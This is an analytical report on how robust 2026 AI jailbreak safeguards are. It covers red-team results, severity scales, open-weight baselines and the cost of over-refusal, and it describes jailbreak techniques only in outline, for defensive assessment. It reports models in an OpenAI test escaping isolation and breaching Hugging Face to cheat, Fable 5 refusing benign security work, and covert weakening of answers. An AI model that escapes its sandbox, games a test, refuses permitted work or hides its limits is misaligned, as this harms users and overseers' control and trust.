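Results from the security company F5 suggest the same. The flagship models that F5 Labs (2026) compared in July 2026 averaged roughly 38% to 53% on performance tests, but their security scores ranged from 16.25 for Grok 4.3 to 93.08 for Claude Sonnet 5. A month later, Fable 5 entered the ranking in first place and Grok 4.5 in last, according to F5 Labs' *Capability Is Closing the Open-Closed Gap, Security Is Not* (2026). Grok 4.7 has since reached third place with a score of 93.31 (F5 Labs, *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*). General capability is unlikely to explain such a large change between neighbouring versions of Grok.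 The developer may have invested seriously in safeguards, or it may have trained the model against the kinds of attack that F5 uses, which would improve the score more than the security.

### Cyber jailbreaks in 2026

AISI has tested OpenAI's cyber safeguards on at least two models this year. AISI's researchers took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, which worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had selected, including tasks with many steps, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but AISI could not verify how well the final version worked.

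GPT-5.6 followed in July. Citing the model's system card, the security company Penligent reports that AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. OpenAI reproduced these attacks and took measures against them before release, but AISI expected further testing to uncover similar ones. If OpenAI was making repairs between rounds, those repairs stopped particular jailbreaks but did not prevent AISI from finding others.

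The jailbreaks also kept working through long tasks such as looking for flaws and developing exploits. In the system card, OpenAI estimates that serious cyber misuse takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model. A narrow jailbreak would probably fail before the end. Suppose an attacker needs a new trick for each exchange, each trick works 90% of the time, and one failure ends the attempt. The chance of getting through 50 exchanges is then 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. A universal jailbreak avoids this problem because the attacker can reuse it in every exchange.

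These figures do not show that GPT-5.6 was harder for AISI's experts to jailbreak than GPT-5.5, despite the monitors OpenAI had added and its huge automated search for universal jailbreaks. It may still have been harder, because "within hours" describes only the fastest successes. Safeguards against cyber misuse do seem to have improved over a longer period. In 2025, AISI found a universal jailbreak for requests outside biology in about ten minutes on one model, whereas finding one for cyber requests on GPT-5.5 took six hours. The comparison is loose because the models differ and AISI did not specify which kind of request took ten minutes.

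In September, OpenAI reported a large improvement in GPT-6 Astra's own resistance to jailbreaks, not counting the classifiers and monitors around it. However, OpenAI cautions in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that its fixed set of jailbreak prompts came from automated attackers instructed to get past earlier GPT models. Those models were therefore bound to do badly, and a new model could score higher just by having different weaknesses. OpenAI partly guarded against this by taking half the prompts from an attacker it had not used in training.

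A second test in the system card provides better evidence. In this test the attackers converse with the model and adjust their strategy to its answers. OpenAI gives them a budget of n attempts and counts the model as successful only if it withstands all of them. If each attempt has a chance s of succeeding, and the attempts are independent, the model withstands all n with probability

(1 − s)ⁿ

A model that fails once in 1,000 attempts has about a 90% chance of withstanding 100 attempts but only a 37% chance of withstanding 1,000. Astra did better than earlier models on this test, even though the attackers were quite different from those OpenAI had used in training. GPT-5.6 Sol had shown no clear gain over GPT-5.5 on a similar test. Astra's refusals therefore seem to generalise better than its predecessors' did, but these are OpenAI's own tests of one layer, and they cannot show how long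 a team like AISI's would need to break the complete system.

The most favourable evidence for Fable 5's safeguards comes from before its launch. Black & White Path's *Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak* reports Anthropic's statement that more than 1,000 hours of external bug-bounty testing had produced no universal jailbreak. The same article says the safeguards collapsed two days after release, and Schneier on Security also covered the news in *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026). These accounts can both be true, because the bounty testers were looking for a universal jailbreak, and a narrow one is enough to justify such a headline.

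The bug-bounty firm 0DIN tried its collection of jailbreaks on three successive Anthropic models. Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, reports that 130 worked on Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. The export controls cut the Fable 5 test short after a few days, so 11 is a minimum, and the shorter test may explain some of the drop. Even so, Fable 5's launch safeguards appear to have stopped many techniques that worked on its predecessors. Hall's figures also show that Anthropic released the model with some known weaknesses still open.

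### What the leaderboard can measure

FAR.AI's AI Security Leaderboard compares models from different developers under nearly the same conditions. The jailbreak components that Timm and colleagues collected can form more than 100 million valid combinations, so their 1,000 random attacks were a small sample. One experienced red-teamer composed the 500 expert attacks by hand.

The researchers tested attacks in three stages to save money. They first tried every attack on eight harmful requests in each of five fields. If an attack succeeded on at least half the requests in a field, they tried it on 24 new ones, again requiring success on at least half. They then tried the remaining attacks on the full set of 72 requests for the field and counted those that succeeded on at least 75% as universal. Outside specialists had reviewed half of the requests to make sure the answers would be harmful whatever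 reason the user gave for asking.

Of the 1,000 random attacks, 63 were universal against Grok 4.5 in at least one field and 18 against Gemini 3.1 Pro. The cost of finding a universal attack is roughly the cost of testing one random attack divided by the share that are universal, which gives $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* puts the cost at $24 for Grok's cyber safeguards alone. FAR.AI adds that some successful attacks used material anyone could find online in about fifteen minutes.

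FAR.AI's figure of $14,000 for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol is only a minimum. The true cost is unknown because the tests could have missed many universal jailbreaks. If u is the share of all combinations that are universal jailbreaks, the chance that 1,000 random attacks include none of them is (1 − u)¹⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when u is about 0.3%. The random test therefore rules out only shares above 0.3% at the usual 95% confidence level. If the sample represented the whole range of combinations, there could still be about 300,000 universal jailbreaks among 100 million combinations. The 500 expert attacks also failed, which makes such a large number less likely, but the expert had not tailored them to any particular model.

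The automatic grading was also strict. Compared with human judgements of 600 responses, it missed 23.6% of successful jailbreaks. At that rate, a jailbreak that worked on 90% of requests would appear to work on about 69% (0.90 × 0.764) and would not count as universal. The problem is smaller for cyber requests, where the grading missed 11.4% of successes. Miss rates were similar for Grok and Gemini, the two models with enough successes to compare, so strict grading probably doesn't explain the differences between developers.

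The team also found no universal jailbreaks in Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, which it tested two weeks earlier. The leaderboard can therefore separate strong safeguards from weak ones, but it is not demanding enough to show whether Fable 5 is harder to break than Opus 4.8. FAR.AI's own experience suggests progress over a longer period. *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* reports that FAR.AI found critical weaknesses in the safeguards of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 in 2025. Timm and colleagues now describe the newest safeguards from the same two companies as much more robust, after more than a year of work on layered defences. This judgement deserves some weight because it comes from people whose job is to break safeguards. According to Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, was until recently fairly pessimistic about defences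 of this kind.

### DeepSeek and the easiest model to misuse

In May 2026 FAR.AI tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, and found that it refused every harmful request made directly. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026), in *Security Stress Test*, then tried three kinds of attack through DeepSeek's own hosted service. The attacks took about 15, 45 and 150 minutes, and each succeeded on 98% to 100% of requests in every field, including cyberattacks. The quickest reused, unchanged, a jailbreak shared on social media for the previous model, DeepSeek-V3.2.

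This is strong evidence that DeepSeek had not done even basic patching. The company could still repair its hosted service, but it can't repair the copies that people have downloaded, and AISI notes that anyone running such a copy can cheaply remove its refusals. The time needed to jailbreak an open-weight model is therefore a poor measure of how well protected it is, because a determined attacker doesn't need a jailbreak.

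Open-weight models also limit what better safeguards on closed models can achieve. The AI Security Institute found that the open models DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.2 performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. CAISI, which measured a broader range of abilities, put DeepSeek about eight months behind. An attacker who cannot jailbreak the best model may therefore be able to wait a few months and use an unprotected model of similar ability.

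AISI nevertheless argues that the delay is valuable. While strong safeguards protect the most capable models, defenders can use those models to repair their systems before attackers can easily get the same abilities. On this argument, a safeguard only has to last until defenders have made those repairs. If their lead over attackers has shrunk to four months and the developer takes two months to get a safeguard right, defenders lose half of that lead.

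### Why the results seem to conflict

Some models have done well in one test and badly in another:

| Model | Tester | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Ubicloud | Standard jailbreak benchmark | Score of 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Timm and colleagues | 1,500 combinations of known techniques | No universal jailbreak |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Hall | A bug-bounty firm's collection | 91 working jailbreaks |
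| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Ubicloud | Standard jailbreak benchmark | Score of 93.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Struppek and colleagues | Three chosen attacks | 98–100% success |
| GPT-5.5 | Timm and colleagues | 1,500 combinations of known techniques | No universal jailbreak |
| GPT-5.5 | AISI, as The Decoder reports | Expert attack on the safeguards | Universal jailbreak in six hours |

Ubicloud, a cloud provider, tested models on a published benchmark with two well-known automated attack methods, and DeepSeek's model looked almost as secure as Anthropic's. But a benchmark that averages over fixed attacks can miss a single public jailbreak that defeats the model completely, like the one Struppek and colleagues used.

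Testers also differ in what they count as a jailbreak. Timm and colleagues require it to work on most requests in a field, but a bug-bounty firm may add one to its collection that doesn't. Davies points out that people on social media often celebrate a single toxic answer, while AISI looks for a method that reliably gets accurate help through a long harmful process. Developers concentrate their defences on a few dangerous subjects, so a model can produce offensive text easily and still be hard to use for a cyberattack.

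The same results can also look reassuring or alarming, depending on whether one counts failed attempts or broken agents. In *Current State of AI Agent Security*, a speaker describes a month-long public contest, apparently the one behind AISI's comparison of capability and resistance. Participants made more than 2 million attempts to get AI agents to break their rules and succeeded about 60,000 times. Roughly 97% of attempts failed, but participants got every agent to break its rules at least once.

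Access explains some of the difference between AISI's results and the leaderboard's. According to BrainAI Pro's *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025), OpenAI gave AISI non-public tools and details of how its safeguards worked, and set up special versions of the system for it to test. AISI sent back more than a dozen reports of weaknesses. OpenAI describes the work as ongoing and not tied to any one launch, so AISI's researchers could build up knowledge that outsiders would lack, and an outsider might need much longer than six hours to find the same jailbreak.

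However, attackers don't always need privileged access. AISI's automated method from February 2026 broke the strongest defences without access to a model's internal workings. It is an adaptive attack, a type that Timm and colleagues left out because running such attacks at the scale of their study would have cost too much. The leaderboard also used only ordinary chat, while AISI tested long tasks in which a model uses tools.

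Timing may also matter, because AISI tested GPT-5.5 before OpenAI had finished updating its safeguards, while FAR.AI tested it at the end of June. OpenAI could have fixed AISI's jailbreak between the two tests, in which case both results were correct at the time. But the leaderboard excluded adaptive attacks, so its result cannot confirm that any such fix worked.

The tests suggest that safeguards on the best-defended models have become much harder to break for people who copy known techniques. Experts who can invent and adapt attacks also have to work harder than in 2024, but a serious criminal group could still put in the hours or days required. This is why assessments of the same record differ. The UK government welcomes "huge strides" in safeguards in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, while Davies thinks developers are still a long way from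 stopping dedicated adversaries. Davies expects attacks to become more complex as defences improve, because AISI's team has responded to each advance over two years with more sophisticated methods.

Automation may soon make expert time a poor measure of how hard safeguards are to break. If a program can search for a jailbreak overnight, people will spend fewer hours on the task even if the safeguards have improved. The cost of computing and the number of attempts an attacker can make before the developer closes the account would then be more informative. Developers can also automate attacks on their own systems, with the advantage that they don't risk being banned. OpenAI already uses an automated attacker, GPT-Red, to train and test its models.

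### Jailbreaks that nobody reports

All of these measurements depend on jailbreaks that somebody was willing to reveal. A criminal group or intelligence agency that finds a good one has a strong reason to keep it secret, because reporting it would lead the developer to fix it. Attackers have long kept valuable software flaws secret too. A fall in the number of publicly known jailbreaks could mean that safeguards have improved, or that the people best able to break them have stopped disclosing what they find.

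This objection is serious for bug-bounty results and public collections such as 0DIN's. Anthropic's 1,000 hours of testing show what people found and chose to submit. A participant who discovered a universal jailbreak might have thought it was worth more than the bounty and kept it. The objection is weaker against AISI's measurements, because its researchers search for jailbreaks from scratch and record how long it takes. Their results do not depend on whether an attacker already has a jailbreak, although a well-funded attacker may have methods that AISI has not thought of.

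An attacker who uses a secret jailbreak throughout a long cyber operation gives the developer many chances to notice it. Using it rarely reduces that risk but also limits the damage, unless the task, such as writing one exploit for widely used software, needs only a few answers.

Sometimes a person announces a universal jailbreak but withholds the method. Outsiders should not accept such a claim on trust, since a screenshot may show a narrow jailbreak, an answer from a weaker fallback model, or harmless information. They also should not dismiss it just because the method is secret, since publishing the method could do harm. An independent tester could check the claim by choosing new harmful requests, supervising the claimant as they run them on the current model, and grading the answers. The tester would need to release only the success rate, and could share the technique with the developer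 in confidence.

Developers could also estimate how many jailbreaks remain unknown, using a method that biologists use to count wild animals. Suppose two teams search independently, one finding a jailbreaks and the other b, with m in common. If every jailbreak is equally easy to find, the total number is about

ab/m

If one team finds 12 jailbreaks and the other finds 10, with six in common, the estimated total is 20, of which the teams have found 16. If they have only one in common, the estimate rises to 120, and most are still unknown. Some jailbreaks are much easier to find than others, so both teams will tend to find the same easy ones and the estimate will be too low. It would especially miss jailbreaks that only a very capable attacker could find, which are also the ones most worth keeping secret.

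## How much does a successful jailbreak give an attacker?

A jailbreak helps an attacker only if the model then does something the attacker could not have done otherwise. That depends on how well the jailbroken model works and on what else the attacker could use, such as ordinary hacking tools or an open-weight model. Recent models lose less of their skill when jailbroken, which makes a jailbreak more valuable, but improvements in open-weight models reduce that value.

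### How much skill a jailbroken model loses

Many jailbreaks can make a model's answers worse, because the model may have to read a request in code, play a character or work through pages of distracting instructions. In 2024 Souly and colleagues found that many published attacks produced poorer answers than a harmless request would have. Nikolić and colleagues named this loss the "jailbreak tax" in 2025. Zhu and colleagues report that Nikolić's team tested eight attacks on models including Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Haiku, using mathematics and biology questions. Some attacks barely reduced the model's performance, while those in which another language model rephrased the request reduced it by more than 90%.

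Findings like these gave developers a second line of defence to cite in a safety case, which is a structured argument that a model is safe enough to release. Developers could claim that a successful jailbreak would leave the attacker with a badly impaired model.

In May 2026 Zhu and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, tested whether this still held for stronger models. They collected 28 jailbreaks, most of them from experienced red-teamers who had been attacking deployed safeguards. They applied these to five Claude models and tested one of them, Opus 4.6, a second time at its maximum reasoning effort. The models answered five sets of multiple-choice questions, mostly on biology, that were harmless in themselves. For each jailbreak the researchers tried ten ways of asking and kept the best result, as a careful attacker would. They then calculated

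loss = 1 − (accuracy with the jailbreak ÷ accuracy without it)

The table gives the accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and the average loss over all five sets:

| Model | GPQA score without a jailbreak | GPQA score with a jailbreak | Average loss over five sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 64.6% | 39.1% | 33% |
| Sonnet 4 | 70.2% | 51.4% | 24% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 74.2% | 56.6% | 19% |
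| Opus 4.5 | 83.3% | 68.5% | 12% |
| Opus 4.6 | 85.9% | 70.9% | 11% |
| Opus 4.6, maximum effort | 92.4% | 87.3% | 8% |

A better model therefore helps an attacker in two ways, because it starts out more capable and loses less of that capability when jailbroken. The strongest model's GPQA score was 1.4 times the weakest model's without a jailbreak and 2.2 times with one. At maximum effort, a jailbroken Opus 4.6 beat an ordinary Sonnet 4.5 on all five sets. Most of what Opus 4.6 lost to the jailbreak was on one set, about planning DNA cloning, where its score fell from 97% to 73%. It lost about 3.5% on average on the other four.

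How much performance a model lost also depended on the type of jailbreak. Nineteen of the 28 hid the request in some kind of code. These greatly reduced the performance of weak models, which often failed to decode the question, and the loss shrank gradually as models improved. For jailbreaks that relied on role play or planted instructions, the loss became small much sooner, and from Sonnet 4 onwards it was typically less than 10%. Jailbreaks that added more text generally reduced performance more.

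These averages weight every jailbreak equally, although most of the 28 do not get past Anthropic's current classifiers. Only the ones that do are useful to an attacker, so Zhu and colleagues also tested the jailbreaks on 25 harmful biology requests. Some complex codes got 52% to 92% of the requests past the classifier, but reduced the model's skill by about a third. Boundary Point Jailbreaking, the automated method that AISI announced in February 2026, got 92% to 100% past and reduced skill by less than 5%. The versions that got past the classifier most often did not degrade the answers more than the others did.

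Zhu and colleagues conclude that safety cases for frontier models should not rely on jailbreaks making the model much less capable. Their evidence is strong for single questions, although they tested only one company's models and used harmless questions in place of dangerous ones.

### Whether the loss is larger on long tasks

The loss was greater on questions that needed more reasoning. Across all the models, it averaged 22% on GPQA and 12% on a set that mainly tests recall. Zhu and colleagues therefore ran a preliminary test on longer tasks, using a version of Opus 4.6 trained not to refuse as a research agent for open-ended biology work. Nine jailbreaks reduced its score by an average of 40%, with reductions ranging from less than 2% to 76%.

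Working in secret seems to be part of the difficulty. By default, the agent decoded its instructions once and then worked in plain language, which a monitor would have noticed. Even when the researchers made it keep using the code, it did so in only about 28% to 77% of its steps, depending on the code. Using the code in every step might have reduced its performance further. But the researchers had adapted jailbreaks designed for single questions, and a skilled attacker could probably find ones better suited to agents.

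Breaking into a network is more like these long tasks than like an exam, so a jailbreak might well reduce a model's performance in cyber misuse by more than the 8% in the table. But it would be unwise to count on that, because AISI's jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 kept working through long cyber tasks.

An accident in July 2026 gives some idea of what a jailbreak could release if it didn't reduce a model's capabilities. OpenAI was testing the cyber skills of several models with reduced safeguards, in an environment meant to be isolated. The models escaped through a previously unknown flaw, moved across several systems and broke into those of Hugging Face, another AI company, according to CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*. They were looking for information that would help them cheat on the test. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* adds that nobody had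 instructed them to target Hugging Face. These were real systems, unlike the simulated networks in most tests. However, the models started inside OpenAI's infrastructure, which an ordinary attacker with a jailbreak would not.

### A scale for the severity of a jailbreak

During the dispute over Fable 5, officials and Anthropic had no agreed way to say how serious Amazon's finding was. In early July, Anthropic published a draft scale called Cyber Jailbreak Severity, or CJS. It resembles the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which has rated software flaws from 0 to 10 for about two decades. The person grading a jailbreak scores it on four axes:

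| Axis | What it measures | When the score is low | When the score is high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have | Scanners or weaker models can do the same | It gives expert-level results or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | How many targets and kinds of attack it works on | It works on a single flaw | It works on many different tasks |
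| Ease of weaponisation | How much work it takes to turn the jailbreak into an attack | It needs skilled prompting and many attempts | It works at the first or second attempt |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | It took months of specialist work, or a trusted researcher has kept it secret | It is already public |

Capability gain concerns security expertise, while ease of weaponisation concerns expertise in prompting language models, so a jailbreak can score high on one and low on the other. Capability gain also depends on how reliable the output is. If the model produces many supposed flaws and only an expert can tell which are real, the attacker still needs security expertise, so the capability gain score is lower.

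The grader adds the four scores and converts the total into a level from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. The grader checks the capability gain first, and if it is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however broad, easy or well known it is. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives an example of each extreme. A publicly shared prompt that switches off a model's safety behaviour for many kinds of attack is CJS-4, while a harmless demonstration of a common attack on website databases, taken from ordinary tutorials, is CJS-0.

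When scores are added, a high score on one axis can make up for a low score on another, so a jailbreak that gives experts a dangerous new ability against a few targets could get the same total as a well-known trick of modest use. Anthropic partly corrects for this by letting the grader raise the level set by the total, but not lower it. The grader may raise it, for instance, if the model has revealed a serious new flaw in widely used software, or if several jailbreaks are much more dangerous together.

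The accuracy of the discoverability score is also limited by what the grader knows. A jailbreak that one trusted researcher found and kept confidential scores zero, but a criminal group may have secretly found it too.

The bug-bounty firm 0DIN describes another system in *Jailbreak Evaluation*. It scores a technique by how many models it affects, how many subjects it can be used for and how dangerous the output is. Its formula has no term for capability gain, so a jailbreak can score highly even if attackers could easily get the same information elsewhere.

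### One flaw graded in 2021 and today

To illustrate capability gain, Anthropic imagines someone jailbreaking a model and getting it to find Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software. The flaw became public in December 2021 and let attackers run their own code on a vast number of servers.

Two of Anthropic's three examples are set in December 2021 and assume that no other tool or model could find the Log4Shell flaw. The jailbreak would have given an attacker a way into systems all over the world that nobody knew to defend. That is a large capability gain, so the jailbreak gets a serious grade. In the third example, someone jailbreaks a present-day model and gets the same result. Every scanner now detects Log4Shell and descriptions of it are everywhere, so the capability gain is zero and the jailbreak is graded CJS-0.

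The model does the same thing each time, and only the attacker's alternatives have changed. An organisation that never updated its software would still be vulnerable today, but an attacker would not need a jailbreak to exploit it.

The same reasoning supports Anthropic's position in the June dispute. If weaker models could do everything that Fable 5 did in Amazon's test, Amazon's technique provided no capability gain on those tasks and would be CJS-0.

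### The Frontier Model Forum's version

Ferreira (2026) reports in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* that by 10 November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum had proposed its own rating system, also modelled on CVSS. The criteria in Ferreira's headline are capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. These correspond to three of Anthropic's four axes, so the basic approach has survived.

The clearest change is that the proposal now comes from the Forum. Anthropic had named Amazon, Microsoft and Google as partners in its draft, and the Forum's members also include Meta and OpenAI. This gives the proposal a better chance of becoming the common language Anthropic wanted for discussions between companies and governments. If it does, a government that hears of a "high" jailbreak from two companies could expect the word to mean roughly the same thing both times.

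### Why the baseline keeps moving

Capability gain is a difference between two quantities:

uplift = J − B

Here J is what an attacker can do with the jailbroken model, and B, the baseline, is what the same attacker can do with the best alternative. Suppose a jailbroken model completes 60 out of 100 attack tasks and the best freely available model completes 20. The jailbreak adds 40 tasks. A year later, a new free model completes 60. The jailbreak now adds nothing and its grade drops to CJS-0, but attackers without it can complete three times as many tasks as before.

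The lower grade is a sensible guide to how urgently the developer should fix the jailbreak, because a fix would no longer prevent anything, but it is a very poor measure of the danger to the public. Jailbreak grades could fall year after year while attacks became easier. A government would therefore also need to track B, by directly testing what people can do with models that anyone can download.

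The answer also depends on what the baseline includes. Suppose five developers sell equally capable models, and someone has found a jailbreak for each. Each developer can say that its own jailbreak adds nothing, because the other four models offer the same abilities. None of them has much reason to act, although attackers would lose a great deal if all five did. A stricter baseline would include only what an attacker can get without defeating another company's safeguards. Anthropic's comparison in the Amazon case meets that standard, provided its results are right, because one of the models it named was open-weight.

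The companies have known about this difficulty for some time. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) calls the "baselining challenge" an open question and suggests that common industry practices might help.

The baseline also depends on the attacker. CSIS, a Washington research institute, compares an attacker's resources to a ladder and says a model can supply some of the missing rungs. A state agency already has most of them, including money, staff and infrastructure, while a novice has very few. The same jailbreak can therefore greatly expand what a novice can do while barely helping the agency. Anthropic's axis for capability gain gives its top score to jailbreaks that help experts, whereas most developers' thresholds for dangerous capability concern help for novices. A jailbreak that turned thousands of novices into mediocre attackers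 could do widespread harm without getting Anthropic's top score.

Measuring uplift properly requires comparing people who have the model with similar people who don't. CSIS cites two biology studies that did this. In one, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. In the other, 153 participants did the laboratory work, and access to models from mid-2025 made no significant difference to how many completed it. A model can evidently help a lot with the written part of a task but little with the task as a whole. A novice doesn't have to do laboratory work to carry out a cyberattack, so good advice is more likely to lead to a completed attack.

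### What open-weight models can do

The baseline for cyber misuse rose sharply in September 2026. In Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, can build complete exploits without human help. About five months earlier, Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview as the first model able to do this with sophisticated exploits. CAISI, which published its assessment twelve days before Anthropic's, found GLM-5.3 to be the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

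A lag of about five months fits AISI's earlier estimate that open models trailed closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks. The five-month figure is rough because Fasano and colleagues describe both models as strong at building exploits, but one could still be stronger than the other.

GLM-5.3 has some safeguards, but Fasano and colleagues got past them 64% to 100% of the time in simulated tests using simple techniques. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Like GLM-5.3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro had weak safeguards, which failed almost every time Struppek and colleagues attacked them. Anthropic competes with Zhipu AI and has an interest in showing that its own safeguards are worth having, but CAISI's separate finding supports the more important claim, about what GLM-5.3 can do.

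The value of a jailbreak therefore declines with time. In April, a jailbreak that unlocked Mythos Preview's skill at writing exploits would have given a criminal group something it could not get anywhere else. By October, the group could download a model with much of that skill. It might prefer the weaker model, because nobody can monitor a private copy or cut off access to it. Comparing the models only on skill will overstate how much the group gains from jailbreaking the hosted one.

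The best closed models have also improved. In October Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026) described five attacks that an unreleased research model had developed against real software. One attack took control of code running in the Chrome browser after a single click by the victim, and another did the same in Linux with no click. The others affected Safari, Android and Windows. If a company released a model like this to the public, a jailbreak for it could again be very valuable, even to someone who already had GLM-5.3. The uplift from a jailbreak depends on how much more capable the best protected model is than the best unprotected one, and both are improving quickly.

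OpenAI calls the present a "defender's window", a period when AI gives defenders an advantage that may be temporary. The window starts to close for each skill once an open-weight model has that skill.

### Who does the grading

Developers wrote both scales. Anthropic drafted one with its Glasswing partners and invited outside comments, and the other comes from the Forum, whose six members all develop AI models. For now, developers also do most of the grading. FAR.AI tests models for many of these companies before release, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that the companies dispute how severe its findings are and decide on their own when to fix them.

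Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* argues that a scale owned by the companies whose models it grades will lack credibility, as it would if software vendors ran their own system for scoring flaws, which some do. It would prefer that the scale belong to an independent body such as OWASP, a non-profit known for ranking software security risks, which is already developing a scoring system for AI flaws in general. The writer is a founding member of that project and so has an interest in its success. Its other founding members include people from Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and US government agencies, so moving the scale there would reduce the developers' influence but not remove it.

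The objection is strongest at the first step of Anthropic's scale. A developer cannot lower a grade after adding up the scores, but it can end the process before then by finding that the capability gain is zero. That finding depends on which other models the developer tests, how hard it tries with each and how difficult the test problems are. A developer that wants a low grade can get one by choosing easy problems. This need not be dishonest, since a company under pressure may sincerely believe that the jailbreak is unimportant.

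Even a fair grade can mislead people who use it for the wrong purpose. Resilient Cyber points out that US government agencies for years set deadlines for fixing software flaws by their CVSS scores, although research had found that choosing flaws by score alone reduced risk no better than choosing at random. The scores measured how bad a flaw could be in theory, not whether anyone was exploiting it. The government's new policy considers actual exploitation and how exposed the affected system is. A jailbreak's danger also depends on its setting, since a technique that is only a nuisance in a customer service chatbot could be a disaster in an agent that controls a company's servers.

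Developers could make their grades easier to trust by publishing the comparison behind each one: the baseline models, the number of attempts, the success rates and the difficulty of the tasks. They could do this without revealing the jailbreak. For the most serious cases, AISI or CAISI could choose the tasks and run the comparison, so that a finding of zero gain would not come from the company that benefits from it.

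## How much do the safeguards cost legitimate users?

The more a jailbreak would help an attacker, the more inconvenience a developer can justify imposing on other users to prevent it. A developer can nearly always stop more misuse by making a classifier stricter. But attackers send only a small share of requests, so most of the extra requests the stricter classifier blocks will be legitimate.

### Why most blocked requests are legitimate

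Suppose that users send a model one million requests about cybersecurity, of which 100 are malicious. A classifier blocks 99% of the malicious requests and 1% of the legitimate ones. It therefore blocks 99 malicious requests and 9,999 legitimate ones, so fewer than 1% of the requests it blocks are malicious.

More generally, suppose a share π of requests is malicious, and the classifier catches a share t of these and wrongly blocks a share f of the others. The share of blocked requests that are malicious is then

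πt / (πt + (1 − π)f)

If one request in 100 were malicious instead of one in 10,000, the same classifier would stop 9,900 malicious requests and 9,900 legitimate ones, so half of its blocks would be justified. A high catch rate is therefore a poor measure of the burden on users unless we also know how common attacks are.

The next table shows what might happen to the original million requests as the developer tightens the threshold. The rates are again invented:

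| Malicious requests stopped | Share of legitimate requests blocked | Legitimate requests blocked | Extra legitimate requests blocked per extra malicious request stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 of 100 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 12 |
| 95 of 100 | 0.3% | 3,000 | 133 |
| 99 of 100 | 1% | 9,999 | 1,750 |
| 100 of 100 | 10% | 99,990 | 89,991 |

If each wrong block delays a user by ten minutes, stopping the last malicious request takes about 15,000 hours of legitimate users' time. That could be worthwhile if the request would have led to an attack on a hospital network, but it would be a waste if the attacker could get the same answer from another model. To stop more attacks without blocking more legitimate users, the developer needs a classifier that is better at telling malicious requests from legitimate ones, and moving the threshold does not improve that ability.

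### What Fable 5's average conceals

Anthropic reported at launch that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. The Hacker News (2026) notes that this figure includes justified blocks, so it is an upper limit on disruption to legitimate users, not a false positive rate.

Anthropic's figure is also an average over all users, most of whom probably never ask about security. Suppose 3% of sessions involve security work, and the safeguards interrupt all of those but only 1% of the others. The average is then 0.03 + 0.97 × 0.01, or about 4%. The figure could therefore be correct even if the safeguards interrupted every session a security specialist had.

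Early tests suggest that the burden varied widely by task. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, from DeepLearning.AI, the testing firm Vals AI found that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. Fable 5 fell back to Opus 4.8 on about 8% of the tasks in Artificial Analysis's general index, mostly science questions. It refused about 35% of the tasks in a test of long agentic work. Difficult technical questions are more common in benchmarks than in ordinary use, so these rates probably overstate the burden on a typical user, but they may be closer to a specialist's experience.

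Security professionals reported similar problems. Valentina Palmiotti, who heads offensive research at IBM's X-Force, wrote that Fable 5 rejected even harmless tasks such as reading a blog post, as SC Media reports. Matt Suiche, a security veteran, found that a request to write secure code triggered the safeguards. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, told CSO that Fable 5 had passed his routine incident-response and forensic work to Opus 4.8, according to longform.social. Anthropic itself classes secure coding and incident response as benign in the categories it published in July.

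The fallback to an older model reduces the burden, but customers who connected their own software to Fable 5 got a refusal unless they had enabled the fallback. Even with the fallback, they lose whatever the newer model would have added. For security work that Fable 5.1 blocks, Anthropic recommends Opus 5 with access through its verification programme.

Fable 5 notifies users when it falls back on a cyber request, but at launch Anthropic had it give weaker answers to some requests about advanced AI development without telling the user. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the company apologised and made these limits visible after researchers objected. In security work, a hidden limit could be worse than a refusal, because a defender might mistake a weakened review for proof that the code was safe.

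### How the rate changed with later models

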